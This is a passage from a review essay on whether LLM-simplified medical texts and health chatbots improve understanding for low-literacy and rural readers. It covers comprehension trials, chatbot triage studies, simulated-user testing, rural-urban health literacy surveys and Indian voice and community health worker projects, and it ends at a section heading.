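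In Google's trial, participants' confidence in their answers did not always match their accuracy. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a scale from −2 to 2, and the simplified texts raised it by 0.24 on average. The increase was statistically significant in five of the six subject areas. The overall gain in accuracy and the gains in the other four areas imply that accuracy fell by about 2 points on average in biology and in literature and philosophy, although confidence rose significantly in both. A fall that small could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra confidence in those two areas was justified. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that a gain in confidence is not a good proxy for a gain in comprehension.

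Patients at Duke overestimated how well they understood doctors' original notes, rating their understanding at an average of 12.6 out of 16 but answering fewer than half the questions correctly. With GPT-4's versions, the rating rose by 18% and the test score by about 60%. The ratings alone would have made GPT-4 look less useful than it was, so a developer can't correct for them by assuming that readers always exaggerate the benefit.

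This matters because much of the favourable evidence on radiology reports consists of ratings. *LLMs Simplify Radiology Reports for Patients*, an account of a meta-analysis, gives average ratings of perceived understanding of 2.16 for the original reports and 4.04 for simplified ones. The Munich trial also used ratings, and its odds ratio of 13 means that patients with simplified reports were far more likely to give a higher comprehension rating. The ratio does not measure how much more they understood, or whether they could have said correctly if their cancer had grown.

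The Munich patients had a median reading time of 2 minutes instead of 7. Faster reading helps someone who is tired or frightened, provided the report is accurate.

### What the rewrites left out or got wrong

Eisinger and colleagues made the most careful check of what gets lost in simplification. They knew in advance which 72 pieces of information each set of three letters should contain, and they had GPT-4 rewrite each letter five times. None of the 15 rewritten letters included everything it should have. GPT-4 left out 11 of the items in at least three of its five attempts. Nine of these explained the reason for something, such as why a patient should avoid a drug, and six were about preventing complications.

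They also found 31 medically incorrect sentences, 3.9% of the total, or about two per letter. In 22 of them, the error was in information that GPT-4 had added. In one letter, the doctors had written that an ultrasound showed no mass in the pancreas, and GPT-4 changed this to a statement that the pancreas had no issues. The new wording is easier to read, but it might falsely reassure a patient with some other pancreatic disease.

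Five of the 72 items were missing from the three GPT-4 letters that Holderried and colleagues gave to their actors. The researchers excluded these items from the main comparison for both versions, since nobody could have learned them from GPT-4's letters. But a patient at home would still miss that information. If we count the five items as missed, the share of information that people fully reported from GPT-4's letters falls from 45.7% to about 42.5%. If people would have reported these items from the doctors' letters as often as the rest, the advantage of GPT-4's letters shrinks from 7 percentage points to 4. The researchers found the same overall pattern when they repeated their analysis with all 72 items, so GPT-4's letters still seem to have helped.

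The letters helped most with medicines, where the share of items fully reported rose from 51% to 67%. GPT-4 had replaced a condensed table of drugs with sentences that explained what each drug was for. Reporting of advice on lifestyle and managing the disease did not improve significantly. After reading GPT-4's letter, people still failed to mention 37% of the items on preventing complications. GPT-4 also left out more on this subject than on any other, so patients who rely on the letter could be worst informed about the warning signs that mean they should go back to a doctor.

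Radiologists in Munich found factual errors in 6% of the simplified CT reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They classed errors as severe in 4% of reports and omissions as severe in 4%, though these groups may overlap. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) quotes Prucker's warning that, without specialists to check the text, patients may receive incorrect information about their illness. The researchers advise patients not to simplify their own reports with a chatbot unless a doctor helps or reviews the result.

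Other teams found no such problems. A clinician who circled the clinical information in both versions of Cork and Hopcroft's letters found nothing lost or invented, and three psychiatrists approved the Korean texts. Differences in the models, prompts and documents may explain some of the variation in results. The checking method also matters, because a reviewer who works through a list of 72 items is much more likely to notice a missing warning than one who reads a fluent letter for general accuracy.

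A readability score is no help here, because leaving out a complicated warning usually improves it.

### Newer models

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or other models that developers have since replaced. Later models may make fewer mistakes, but there is less evidence on whether readers understand their simplified texts better.

In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking explain one brain scan report in simple terms. They randomly assigned 803 Mechanical Turk workers to read either the explanation or the original. Those who read the explanation scored an average of 5.78 out of 7 on a quiz, compared with 5.61 for those who read the original. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

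People who read the original already got 80% of the questions right, so there was little left to gain, and the study used only one report. The result therefore doesn't mean that the newer model was worse at simplifying than GPT-4.

The participants' literacy scores are also puzzling. More than 80% had a degree, yet 73% scored in the inadequate or marginal range on the Short Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (S-TOFHLA), a reading test that few graduates should find so hard. Participants received 25 cents each, and some may have rushed. Alarifi and colleagues did not publish quiz results for each version by literacy level, which would have been more useful here than the average.

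Anxiety was the same in both groups, so the randomised comparison does not support the idea that simplifying the report made patients more anxious. People who scored higher on the quiz did tend to be more anxious, and the researchers suggest that clearer information may frighten patients, but this is a correlation among individuals. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a survey at the University of California, San Francisco, that suggested AI summaries could reduce worry.

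*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) compared three models, including DeepSeek-R1, and then studied 800 patients. All three models improved readability, but patients with more education understood the reports better. According to RT Medical, researchers at Emory University in Atlanta used GPT-5 to build an app with summaries, clickable terms and videos. Patients said their comprehension improved, but as in the Munich and South Korean studies, it is unclear whether they actually understood more.

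### Readers the trials missed

Google's trial used an online survey, and participants had to be native English speakers or use English as a primary language. It excluded people with a background in the subject they would read about. About two-thirds of participants were extremely confident in their English, and no more than 3% had left school without a diploma.

Recruitment in other trials also favoured capable readers. The Duke patients had to be able to read English and use a patient portal, and Kumar and colleagues think this probably selected people with higher health literacy. Of the 38 Tübingen actors whose education is known, 24 had a university degree. So did eight of Cork and Hopcroft's 15 representatives, and all 15 spoke English as their first language. Seo and colleagues did not ask about education or health literacy. None of these trials reported results separately for rural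 and urban readers.

Ayre and colleagues welcomed the Tübingen study but want future studies to include real patients and the groups with most to gain, such as people from culturally and linguistically diverse communities, older adults and people with intellectual disabilities. Earlier studies of simplified text included some people who have trouble reading, but the studies were very small. Guidroz and colleagues cite German research with 18 people with intellectual disabilities and a Spanish experiment with 23 people with dyslexia.

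*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* gives some evidence about readers whom Google would have screened out. In this trial, researchers gave 121 people with limited English either a machine or a professional translation of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. People counted as understanding the treatment's purpose if they identified its main goal and knew that the medicines could not cure the disease completely. Ten of the 61 people with the machine translation did both, as did nine of the 60 with the professional one.

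Fewer than half the participants correctly answered the true-or-false question about a cure, which was the easier of the two. Random guessing would have produced about half correct answers, so the result suggests that many participants believed the treatment would cure them.

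## When people question a chatbot instead of reading a page

In the trials of rewritten texts, everyone in a group read the same words. Chatbot users write their own questions, get answers that depend on the wording, and can ask again if they don't understand. A readability formula can score a chatbot's reply, but it doesn't measure whether the person gave enough detail to get a useful reply or picked the right advice out of it. In the largest trial of people using chatbots for medical decisions, most of the problems arose at those two points.

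### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026; preprint 2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having symptoms at home, then say what might be wrong and what they would do. Their choices ranged from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors helped write the trial's ten scenarios, which included a common cold and a life-threatening bleed on the brain.

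The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used any source they liked, such as a web search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs. The table combines the researchers' summary with figures from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

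| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

On average, the LLMs alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, nearly three times as often as the people who used them.

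The control group did clearly better at naming the condition, but all four groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, which matters more to someone who is ill. The researchers' summary concludes that people are better off without chatbots, but that is true only of naming the condition.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the results for the LLMs alone are somewhat misleading because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. Her point helps explain the gap, but the comparison with the control group doesn't depend on the LLM-only results.

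### Where the advice got lost

The LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 65 to 73% of their conversations with participants. So accuracy fell by roughly 25 percentage points because of how the conversation went, and by at least 30 more between the chatbot's reply and the person's final answer. Simpler wording could have reduced only the second loss.

The first loss came partly from missing details. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave incomplete or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026). One participant did not mention where the pain was, and Command R+ missed the gallstones. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Two people described almost the same headache to GPT-4o, which treated one as an emergency and the other as minor. Bean and colleagues found that saying a headache had developed "suddenly" could change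 the answer dramatically.

An LLM should respond to the word "sudden", since a sudden severe headache can be a sign of bleeding on the brain. But a patient may not know that the suddenness matters, whereas a doctor would ask about it.

The second loss seems to have occurred when users chose between suggestions. The LLMs offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. Users included about 1.3 in their final answers, and only about a third of those were right. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes replies that mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. A reply could use very short words to suggest a migraine or a brain haemorrhage and still leave someone unsure whether to rest or go to hospital.

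Laypeople may also find better answers harder to understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a 2026 comparison of chatbots, ten laypeople and five doctors rated answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that the doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The sample of laypeople was tiny, and all of them had a degree or were studying for one.

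The Oxford trial was artificial in ways that could have affected the results in either direction. Participants read about their symptoms in a script, whereas sick people feel their own symptoms but may be frightened or confused. The researchers used LLMs without the instructions that companies add to consumer chatbots. Because people took part online, the trial probably missed many of those who struggle most with reading and typing.

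### Newer models, and chatbots that ask the questions

Developers have since replaced all three LLMs, but the newer ones still misjudge urgency. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, announced in January 2026, underestimated the severity of more than half of medical emergencies.

Part of the problem may be how researchers test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the urgency of the same cases in two formats. They were right 63.6% of the time when they had to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if they would normally ask for more information, and 70.1% of the time when the question used natural wording. GPT-5.3 Instant, added later, scored 72.9% and 81.5%. No members of the public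 took part, so these results can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has closed.

A better model might not close this gap unless the chatbot also helps users describe their problem. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final ones in 66 cases. Much of a doctor's skill lies in getting that history from people who do not know what is relevant. Bean and colleagues likewise expect that a chatbot for the public would have to ask for information rather than rely on users to know what to say.

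In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's experimental medical chatbot, AMIE, interviewed patients by text before their urgent care appointments while a doctor supervised live. None of the conversations met the researchers' criteria for a safety alert. However, about 7% of the people who enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices, and many needed a lot of help with the technology before they could start. Someone using a chatbot alone at home would not have that help or a doctor's supervision.

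### Plain questions and misspelled ones

People who read poorly often write poorly too, so it matters whether a chatbot gives worse answers to badly written questions. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested this in *The Medium is the Message* (2025) with 208 patient cases, most of them posts from an online medical forum. They made nine altered versions of the messages, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or dramatic language, without changing the medical facts. They asked GPT-4 and three other models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test.

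When the researchers altered the question, advice on managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than when they repeated the original. Some of the changes were dangerous. The share of cases in which a model wrongly switched to telling someone to manage at home rose by 1.8 points with typos, 4.6 with all lower-case letters and 5.9 with dramatic language.

In simulated conversations, changes to the text lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points on average. Typos lowered it by 6.5 points, exclamation marks by 7.6 and capital letters by 8.0. Because these effects were similar, spelling mistakes don't seem to be a special problem. Gourabathina and colleagues also interpret their results as general brittleness. They generated the errors with software, which may not reproduce the mistakes of someone who spells a drug's name by its sound.

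Newer models seem to have the milder problem of leaving information out. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,320 versions of 60 low-risk medical questions, in English and Chinese, and put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models. Half used accurate medical terms and a clear structure. The other half asked for the same information in the less technical, less organised way that the researchers associate with low health literacy.

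All five models gave less complete answers to the second kind of question. The difference was small, averaging about 0.12 points on a five-point scale of how much important information was missing. Switching from Claude to Llama 3.3 made about five times as much difference. Informal language alone had almost no effect, but vague questions got less complete answers. Two medically trained researchers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

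This compares well with older models. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reported that answers were less accurate for people with less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. The studies' methods differ too much to measure the improvement, though.

It is also unclear whether the less complete answers would leave anyone worse informed, because Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to score the answers' completeness and did not test readers. Some of their questions were about details such as the role of bone-dissolving cells in osteoporosis, and a person who asks a vague question may learn more from an answer that leaves out such details. Leaving out next steps or warning signs would be more serious.

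Xu and colleagues also tried telling the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the wording. This improved completeness for most models, especially Claude and Qwen, but DeepSeek left out slightly more than before.

### Asking for a simpler answer

The best argument for conversation is that a page cannot respond to the person reading it. Developers of a diabetes chatbot in Kenya helped create a profile of a typical user who has been told to eat brown rice and oats but can afford only maize and wheat flour. She asks what she should do. A leaflet recommending brown rice would not help her, even if it were written at a grade 4 reading level. Patients who kept diaries of their chatbot use for *More than Decision Support* (2026) also got help describing symptoms and preparing questions.

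Someone who doesn't know the word "fibrosis" can ask the chatbot for a definition, an example or a simpler explanation. But they first have to notice that they have misunderstood, which people often fail to do. The Duke patients described earlier thought they understood their doctors' notes much better than they did. A person who thinks "twice daily" means two tablets a day has no reason to ask. People who find typing hard may also give up after one or two questions, unless they have a voice service.

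Asking a chatbot for a particular grade level can improve the readability score a lot, as in the kidney transplant study described earlier, although AI rewrites often still miss the target. A better score doesn't show that people learn more, and someone who reads poorly is unlikely to know that grade levels exist. "Explain it more simply" is a more natural request, and a chatbot might respond by adding an explanation or an analogy instead of just using shorter words.

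Most readability studies miss all of this because they score only the first reply. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Cancer Patient Education*, Zhang, Shi and Zhang (2026) entered 22 prompts into four chatbots and asked no follow-up questions. Some prompts were just a topic, such as "HPV" or "Gum cancer". All four chatbots' replies averaged well above a grade 6 reading level, but the researchers acknowledge that users might have got simpler explanations by asking for them.

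Their Flesch–Kincaid figures also look wrong. The averages for ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity, in the order the table lists them, are 12.65, 13.65, 14.65 and 15.65. Each is exactly one grade above the last, which looks like the result of dragging a cell down a spreadsheet. Gemini's figure also conflicts with its other scores. A grade of 14.65 and a Reading Ease score of 52.59 would together require about 35 words per sentence. Sentences that long would put its Gunning Fog score at 14 or higher, but the study gives 11.10.

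A better design would measure what people know after the conversation. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), participants first took the S-TOFHLA reading test. They then talked to a person or a chatbot about a hospital discharge note they could not see, and answered questions about it. With enough weak readers, this design could show whether they ask for the help they need. Researchers could also use it to compare a chatbot that waits for questions with one that checks understanding by teach-back.

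### Simulated users on WhatsApp

Trials with people are slow, so developers increasingly test chatbots on simulated users, LLMs playing patients. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used this method on three WhatsApp health chatbots: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for women with diabetes in Kenya and one for lung patients in India. Many of the real users do not speak English as a first language, and some in India live in rural areas. Two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind SIM-UT.

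Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users, following a profile and a scenario for up to ten exchanges. Some users mixed Hindi and English, misspelled the names of medicines, or knew a pill only by its colour and shape. Another copy of Claude judged each conversation. Across more than 5,000 turns, the chatbots often recognised an emergency but backed down when the user minimised it, the researchers found. The researchers then revised the chatbots' instructions and surrounding software.

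| Symptom | What the user added | Reply before the changes | Reply after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby moving less at 32 weeks of pregnancy | She had felt a few small movements, and babies sleep a lot | This can be normal | Still an emergency |
| Bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy | It happened after sex and had stopped | Usually not a problem | Still needs urgent care, even after six attempts to play it down |
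| Possible meningitis in a child | Light was bothering him less | The infection could be clearing up | Would not say it was safe to wait until morning, but advised only a clinic or pharmacy "soon" |

In Kenya, the chatbots did not back down in only two of nine such scenarios at first, but in all nine after the changes. The South African case in the last row was still unsafe, because a child who may have meningitis needs emergency care.

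The unsafe replies were easy to read. One, "Feeling a couple of small movements can be normal", scores 5.0 on Flesch–Kincaid. The corrected reply, "Decreased movement for a whole day at 32 weeks is an emergency", scores 7.8 if "32" counts as three syllables, so a developer who chose the reply with the lower grade would pick the unsafe one.

Some failures came from how the software handled users' messages rather than from wording. In one test, it ended the session when a new mother with a blood pressure warning replied politely. In another, a user reported voices telling her to harm her baby, and the software sent her message to the main menu instead of to a person.

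Mittal and colleagues also had Claude judge whether the replies used plain language that typical users could understand. In South Africa, the ChatGPT-based version's pass rate for communication quality, which included plain language and message length, rose from 42% to 97%. Language that typical users can understand is a more sensible target than a grade level, but the researchers did not check whether teachers or parents understood the messages.

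### Does a simulated weak reader behave like a real one?

Simulated users are good at exposing faults like these. If a chatbot tells a simulated pregnant woman that bleeding is fine, the reply is dangerous even if the simulation is unrealistic. Realism matters much more when researchers use simulated users to estimate how many people will understand the advice.

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, ran 500 simulated conversations with a chatbot that helps choose an antidepressant. The chatbot's top match for a medical fact was right 47.6% of the time for simulated patients with limited health literacy and 81.9% for those with the highest level. The researchers had told the LLM to make the patients' language vaguer, for example by changing "individual psychotherapy" to "talked to someone". The chatbot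 may serve some patients badly, but the size of the gap depends on how vague the researchers made the language. Real patients might describe their therapy more clearly or not mention it at all.

Researchers usually ask experts to judge whether simulated patients are realistic. In *DischargeBench* (2026), two emergency doctors talked to 48 simulated patients and rated whether their language suited their assigned health literacy. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three PhD students rated 100 simulated conversations. Mittal and colleagues went further by having local staff compare the profiles with samples of real conversations. These checks can catch unrealistic language, but they can miss a simulated patient that sounds realistic and understands far more than the real patient would.

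There is some evidence that simulated users behave differently from real people. In the Oxford trial, simulated users did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), an LLM answered questions in place of patients. On one question, it never chose "I don't know", though real patients sometimes did. On another, it tended to choose advice to avoid strenuous exercise, while real patients more often said they didn't know. Mittal and colleagues had to script resistance into their simulated users because LLMs are unrealistically cooperative by default.

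To show that a simulated low-literacy user behaves like a real one, researchers would need to recruit people who score low on a named health literacy test and give them the same scenarios and chatbots as the simulated users. They could then compare which symptoms each group left out, how often each asked for an explanation, and what each decided to do. The simulation should also predict which chatbot works better for a new group of people, in scenarios the researchers did not use to adjust it. A fair standard would be that it predicts the new group's mistakes about as well as results from another group of real low-scoring people do.

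## Rural readers and listeners: surveys and field projects

Rural people often live far from a doctor, so they may have more reason than most to ask a chatbot about their health. Users in underserved rural parts of the United States send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 health messages a week, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

That figure counts messages, not people, and one person can send many. OpenAI averaged four weeks in late 2025 and included only places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general or children's hospital, so it left out rural towns that have a hospital. The weekly figure may also be wrong. OpenAI's state-by-state list for "a sample month" adds up to about 555,000 messages, but four weeks at the stated rate would produce about 2.3 million. Either the list covers a single week or the weekly figure is about four times too high.

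OpenAI did not measure how well the senders read. The senders can at least type or dictate a question, so probably few of them are among the weakest readers.

Rural readers may find health information harder to understand because of where they live, or only because more of them left school early. If schooling explains the difference, wording that suits low-literacy readers in Detroit should also suit low-literacy readers in rural Michigan.

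### Health literacy in town and country

Aljassim and Ostini (2020), in *Health literacy in rural and urban populations*, reviewed 19 studies, most of which found higher health literacy in urban populations. The gap was more common in developing countries than in developed ones. It often disappeared when researchers took people's other characteristics into account. *Urban–rural differences in health literacy in the metropolitan area of Berlin, Germany* (Haeger, Lech and colleagues, 2023) reports that just over half of the 19 studies reached this conclusion.

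Four surveys show how much the result depends on the place and the measure. *Health literacy skills in rural and urban populations* (Zahnd, Scaife and Francis, 2009) uses the 2003 US literacy survey described at the start, which set tasks for more than 19,000 adults (*The Health Literacy of American Adults*). Haeger and colleagues used a survey of Berlin and the surrounding state, where most of the rural participants lived in villages and small towns. *The Urban-Rural Disparity in the Status and Risk Factors of Health Literacy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) draws on household visits across Henan, a province in central China. *Health literacy and urban–rural disparities* (Yao, Tang and Yang, 2026) draws on interviews with patients who had conditions such as stroke, epilepsy and dementia at one hospital in Ningbo, on China's east coast.

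| Survey | People | Health literacy measure | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 | Adults nationwide | Test with 28 health tasks | Lower average | Higher average |
| Berlin area, 2016 | 1,822 adults aged 35 and over | HLS-EU-Q16: 16 questions on how easy people find health tasks, scored from 0 to 50 | 35.73 | 34.10 |
| Henan, 2017–18 | 78,646 people aged 15 to 69 | Chinese Resident Health Literacy Scale: 50 scored questions, pass mark 80% | 8.1% passed | 16.9% passed |
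| Ningbo, 2022–25 | 1,120 neurology patients | Brief Health Literacy Screen: three questions on people's own difficulties | 44.2% low | 28.6% low |

All of these measures test more than whether someone can understand a page of medical advice. The Chinese scale covers health knowledge and healthy habits as well as skills, so a villager who could follow the advice might still fail because she has never come across it. In the American test, RTI International (2020) counts only 3 clinical tasks among the 28, with 14 on prevention and 11 on finding one's way around the health system.

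### How schooling can create a rural gap

In Henan, 47.8% of urban residents had finished high school, compared with 23.0% of rural residents. Schooling is therefore a likely confounder. Because it differs between the two groups and probably also affects the result, it can make residence look like a cause when it is not.

Suppose that 25% of people who finished high school pass the test and 5% of everyone else, wherever they live. The pass rates would then be:

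Urban: 0.478 × 25 + 0.522 × 5 ≈ 14.6%

Rural: 0.230 × 25 + 0.770 × 5 ≈ 9.6%

Rural residents would pass about a third less often, although living in the country makes no difference at all in this example.

The actual gap was wider, at 16.9% against 8.1%. High school completion could explain the whole gap only if almost nobody who left school earlier passed, which is hard to believe. Finer differences in schooling probably matter too, and age, occupation or something about rural life itself may as well. About 74% of the rural residents worked in farming, compared with 12% of the urban ones. Wang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so their results do not show how large the gap would be between rural and urban residents with the same schooling.

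In the American survey data analysed by Zahnd and colleagues, rural adults did worse than urban adults, before adjustment, on health literacy and on all three kinds of general literacy measured, which were prose, documents (such as forms and tables) and arithmetic with printed figures. After adjustment for known confounders, the two groups no longer differed significantly in health or prose literacy. Rural adults then did slightly better on documents and arithmetic, the skills a person needs to work out a dose from a medicine label.

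Around Berlin, rural residents scored 1.63 points higher than urban residents even before adjustment. Each answer runs from 1 to 4, and Haeger and colleagues converted the average to a 50-point scale, so the gap is about a tenth of a point per question. The survey organisers had balanced the sample by age, sex and education, which partly explains why no rural disadvantage appeared. Low earners made up 41.2% of both groups. After adjustment for education, age, income and other factors, urban residents scored 1.7 points lower than rural ones, while low earners scored 4.4 points lower than high earners.

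Haghdoost and Karamouzian found a similar result in a national survey in Iran. After adjustment, rural residents scored 0.26 points higher than urban ones, a much smaller difference than the effect of education, which was at least 4.35 points.

In Ningbo, by contrast, rural patients were still 1.42 times as likely as urban patients to have low health literacy (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.68) after Yao and colleagues adjusted for education, income, age, disability and several other factors. The gap by education was larger, with patients who had no more than primary education 2.42 times as likely to score low as those with postgraduate degrees. Yao and colleagues report an unadjusted rural-urban ratio of 1.68, but their percentages give 1.55, so it is unclear how much the adjustment reduced the rural gap.

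The patients in Ningbo also had conditions that can affect reading directly. Relatives answered for those with severe cognitive impairment, and a patient who has needed help with leaflets since her stroke counts as having low health literacy, even if she read well before. Still, residence could plausibly matter more in China than in the United States. Six years at a poorly funded village school may teach less than six years at a good city school, and a survey that records only the level of schooling would treat them as equal.

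So living in a rural area seems to add little to what we can predict from a person's background in the United States, and perhaps more in parts of China. The unadjusted figures are still useful, because a clinic has to serve its actual patients, whatever their backgrounds. In Henan, nearly 92% of rural residents fell short of the pass mark, but so did 83% of urban residents. A health service that gave its plainest material only to villages would miss most of the people in the city who need it.

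### Confidence is not reading skill

Rural residents scored higher than urban residents on a self-report scale around Berlin, but lower on a test in the raw American results. The choice of measure could easily account for some of this contrast, though the countries also differ in many ways. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes the European questionnaires as measuring perceived health literacy, and people's answers depend on what they have had to deal with. A villager whose family doctor has known her for years may truthfully say that medical advice is easy to understand, while a Berliner who sees three specialists finds it hard, even if he reads better than she does.

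A recent American survey shows the same thing within one questionnaire. *Health Literacy in Rural Communities* (Rozga) compared rural and non-rural adults in Michigan and Virginia in 2025, using the online panel company that also supplied participants for the Australian trial. Rural residents of both states were less confident than other residents about choosing insurance, disputing a medical bill or dealing with an unresponsive insurer or hospital. They were no less confident about following a doctor's directions, and in Virginia they were more confident.

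Rozga suggests that rural Americans have less trouble understanding medical information than getting the health system to respond to them. If so, rewriting health leaflets would do little to solve their main problem. Over 80% of people in each state were highly confident that they could follow a doctor's directions, but Rozga acknowledges that confidence may not reflect ability, and the prescription-label studies suggest that many people misread such directions without noticing. Rozga also acknowledges that the survey did not adjust for education or income.

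Dividing people into rural and urban can also hide differences between more and less rural areas. In an earlier Michigan survey that ranked counties by how rural they were, confidence was lowest in the middle group, not the most rural.

None of these surveys tested whether readability scores predict understanding differently for rural and urban people. Researchers could find out by giving both groups the same easy and hard texts, matching participants on a reading test, and checking whether rural readers lose more correct answers than urban readers when the grade level is higher. The trials already described did not compare rural with urban readers, so they cannot answer this question either. The American survey gives some reason to expect that reading skill would matter far more than where people live, but that is only a guess about what such an experiment would find.

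### A phone call instead of a page

Many rural people cannot read, so a leaflet will not help them, whatever its grade level, unless someone reads it to them. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) cites national figures showing that more than half of Indian women in the poorest fifth of the population cannot read at all.

Mbanda (2021) describes research on one alternative, visual aids ranging from drawings to videos, which can help people with low literacy remember what they hear. But pictures need testing too, because adding one to a pill label slightly reduced understanding in the trial of standard dosing times.

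Kilkari, an Indian phone service that plays recorded messages about pregnancy and infant health, has reached more than 10 million subscribers and made about 1.2 million calls a day. But recordings cannot answer questions. Older interactive services mostly had callers press keys, although a 2009 experiment found that both literate and low-literate users completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech system than with an equivalent system that used keys.

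FormBharo ("fill the form" in Hindi) lets callers speak in their own words. Dalmia and colleagues are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, a charity for mothers and children, to enrol low-income, Hindi-speaking women in a programme of care before and after birth. It collects details such as the caller's name, her district and how many months pregnant she is, but does not give health advice.

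At each turn of the call, a speech recogniser converts the caller's answer into text, and an LLM picks out the details the form needs. Ordinary software then checks them, for example by confirming that a phone number has ten digits, and selects the next question. Another LLM words the question, and a synthetic voice reads it out. If the answer fails the check, the system asks again.

Dalmia and colleagues tested how accurately FormBharo fills in a form from callers' spoken answers, but did not test whether callers understood FormBharo. Five Hindi-speaking women recorded scripted answers, some with background noise, far from the microphone, or at an unusual speed. The researchers combined the recordings into 960 simulated calls, which they used to test 11 LLMs. Given perfect transcripts, the LLMs filled in 93% to 100% of the form's fields correctly. With transcripts from three speech recognisers,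 typical accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, and one LLM's accuracy fell by 41 points.

The recogniser and LLM that the researchers chose for the pilot got 92.5% of fields right and about one in 13 wrong. A wrong entry could delay or prevent a woman's care. Accuracy will probably be lower on real calls, because the scripted answers were complete and tidy, while real callers hesitate, correct themselves and sometimes answer a different question.

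The speech tests had a problem much like the one with readability formulas, because a quick count of words favoured a recogniser that served callers worse. Speech recognisers are usually measured by word error rate, a count of the words they get wrong. By that measure, a recogniser called Nova-3 was the best of five. But a harmless spelling difference counts as much as a wrong number. When the researchers ignored differences that did not change the meaning or the sound much, Nova-3 dropped to fourth. It also led to the worst-filled forms of the three recognisers in the final test.

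Mothers and health workers have tried FormBharo and given feedback, but the published results come only from the simulated calls. Dalmia and colleagues did not evaluate the synthetic voice either. We therefore do not know how many callers misheard a question or confidently answered one they had misunderstood.

### Advice from a health worker

In much of rural India, ASHAs explain health advice. An ASHA is a woman from the village who gets two to four weeks of training as a community health worker, and there are more than a million of them. She knows the family and can notice when someone looks confused, so she may be able to help people understand difficult text.

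Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 ASHAs from 12 villages in southern Rajasthan. A colleague handed each ASHA a phone and told her that a woman wanted advice. The caller was an actor with a script. In ten of the calls, the caller played a mother who wanted to space her births but had heard worrying things about a contraceptive injection. In the other ten, the caller played a mother of four daughters whose family wanted a son. The researchers asked the ASHAs for consent afterwards.

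All ten ASHAs in the birth-spacing calls named at least one method of contraception, and most named two or three, but their instructions on how to use a method were often incomplete or inconsistent. One recommended a weekly pill and then admitted she had forgotten the details. Another said she knew little about how to use the pill and went back to recommending condoms. A third did much better. She described several options, explained why a mother's body needs time to recover, and offered to speak to the mother-in-law.

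A transcript of the weaker calls could score very well on a readability formula even though the caller would still not know how to use any of the methods. A list of short product names and the sentence "There is no problem" would require only a primary-school reading level.

ASHAs who knew the right answer did not always give it. When one caller asked whether it could be harmful to get pregnant again nine months after giving birth, an ASHA told her twice that it could not. In an interview afterwards, the same ASHA correctly described the risks of a short gap between births.

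Many callers had worries that a clearer medical explanation would not resolve. For example, a woman who asks who will cook while she recovers from an operation needs a plan. When callers raised problems like this, the ASHAs often returned to the medical risks or told the caller that her family would agree. Several said in interviews that when a family declines their advice, they visit again and repeat the explanation.

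The calls were short, unannounced and involved a stranger, whereas real counselling can take several visits over weeks. Sehgal and colleagues warn against treating the calls as a record of normal practice. They also did not test what a listener would have understood. Even so, a spoken explanation from a trusted person can leave out as much as a badly simplified page, and should be checked in the same way.

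The ASHAs then tried a chatbot that played a reluctant client. The researchers meant it only for training, but several of the women suggested playing its voice to families or asking it for medical facts. Advice from an LLM may therefore reach villagers who never use a chatbot, and the health worker who passes it on may not be able to tell whether it is right.

### What local organisations asked for

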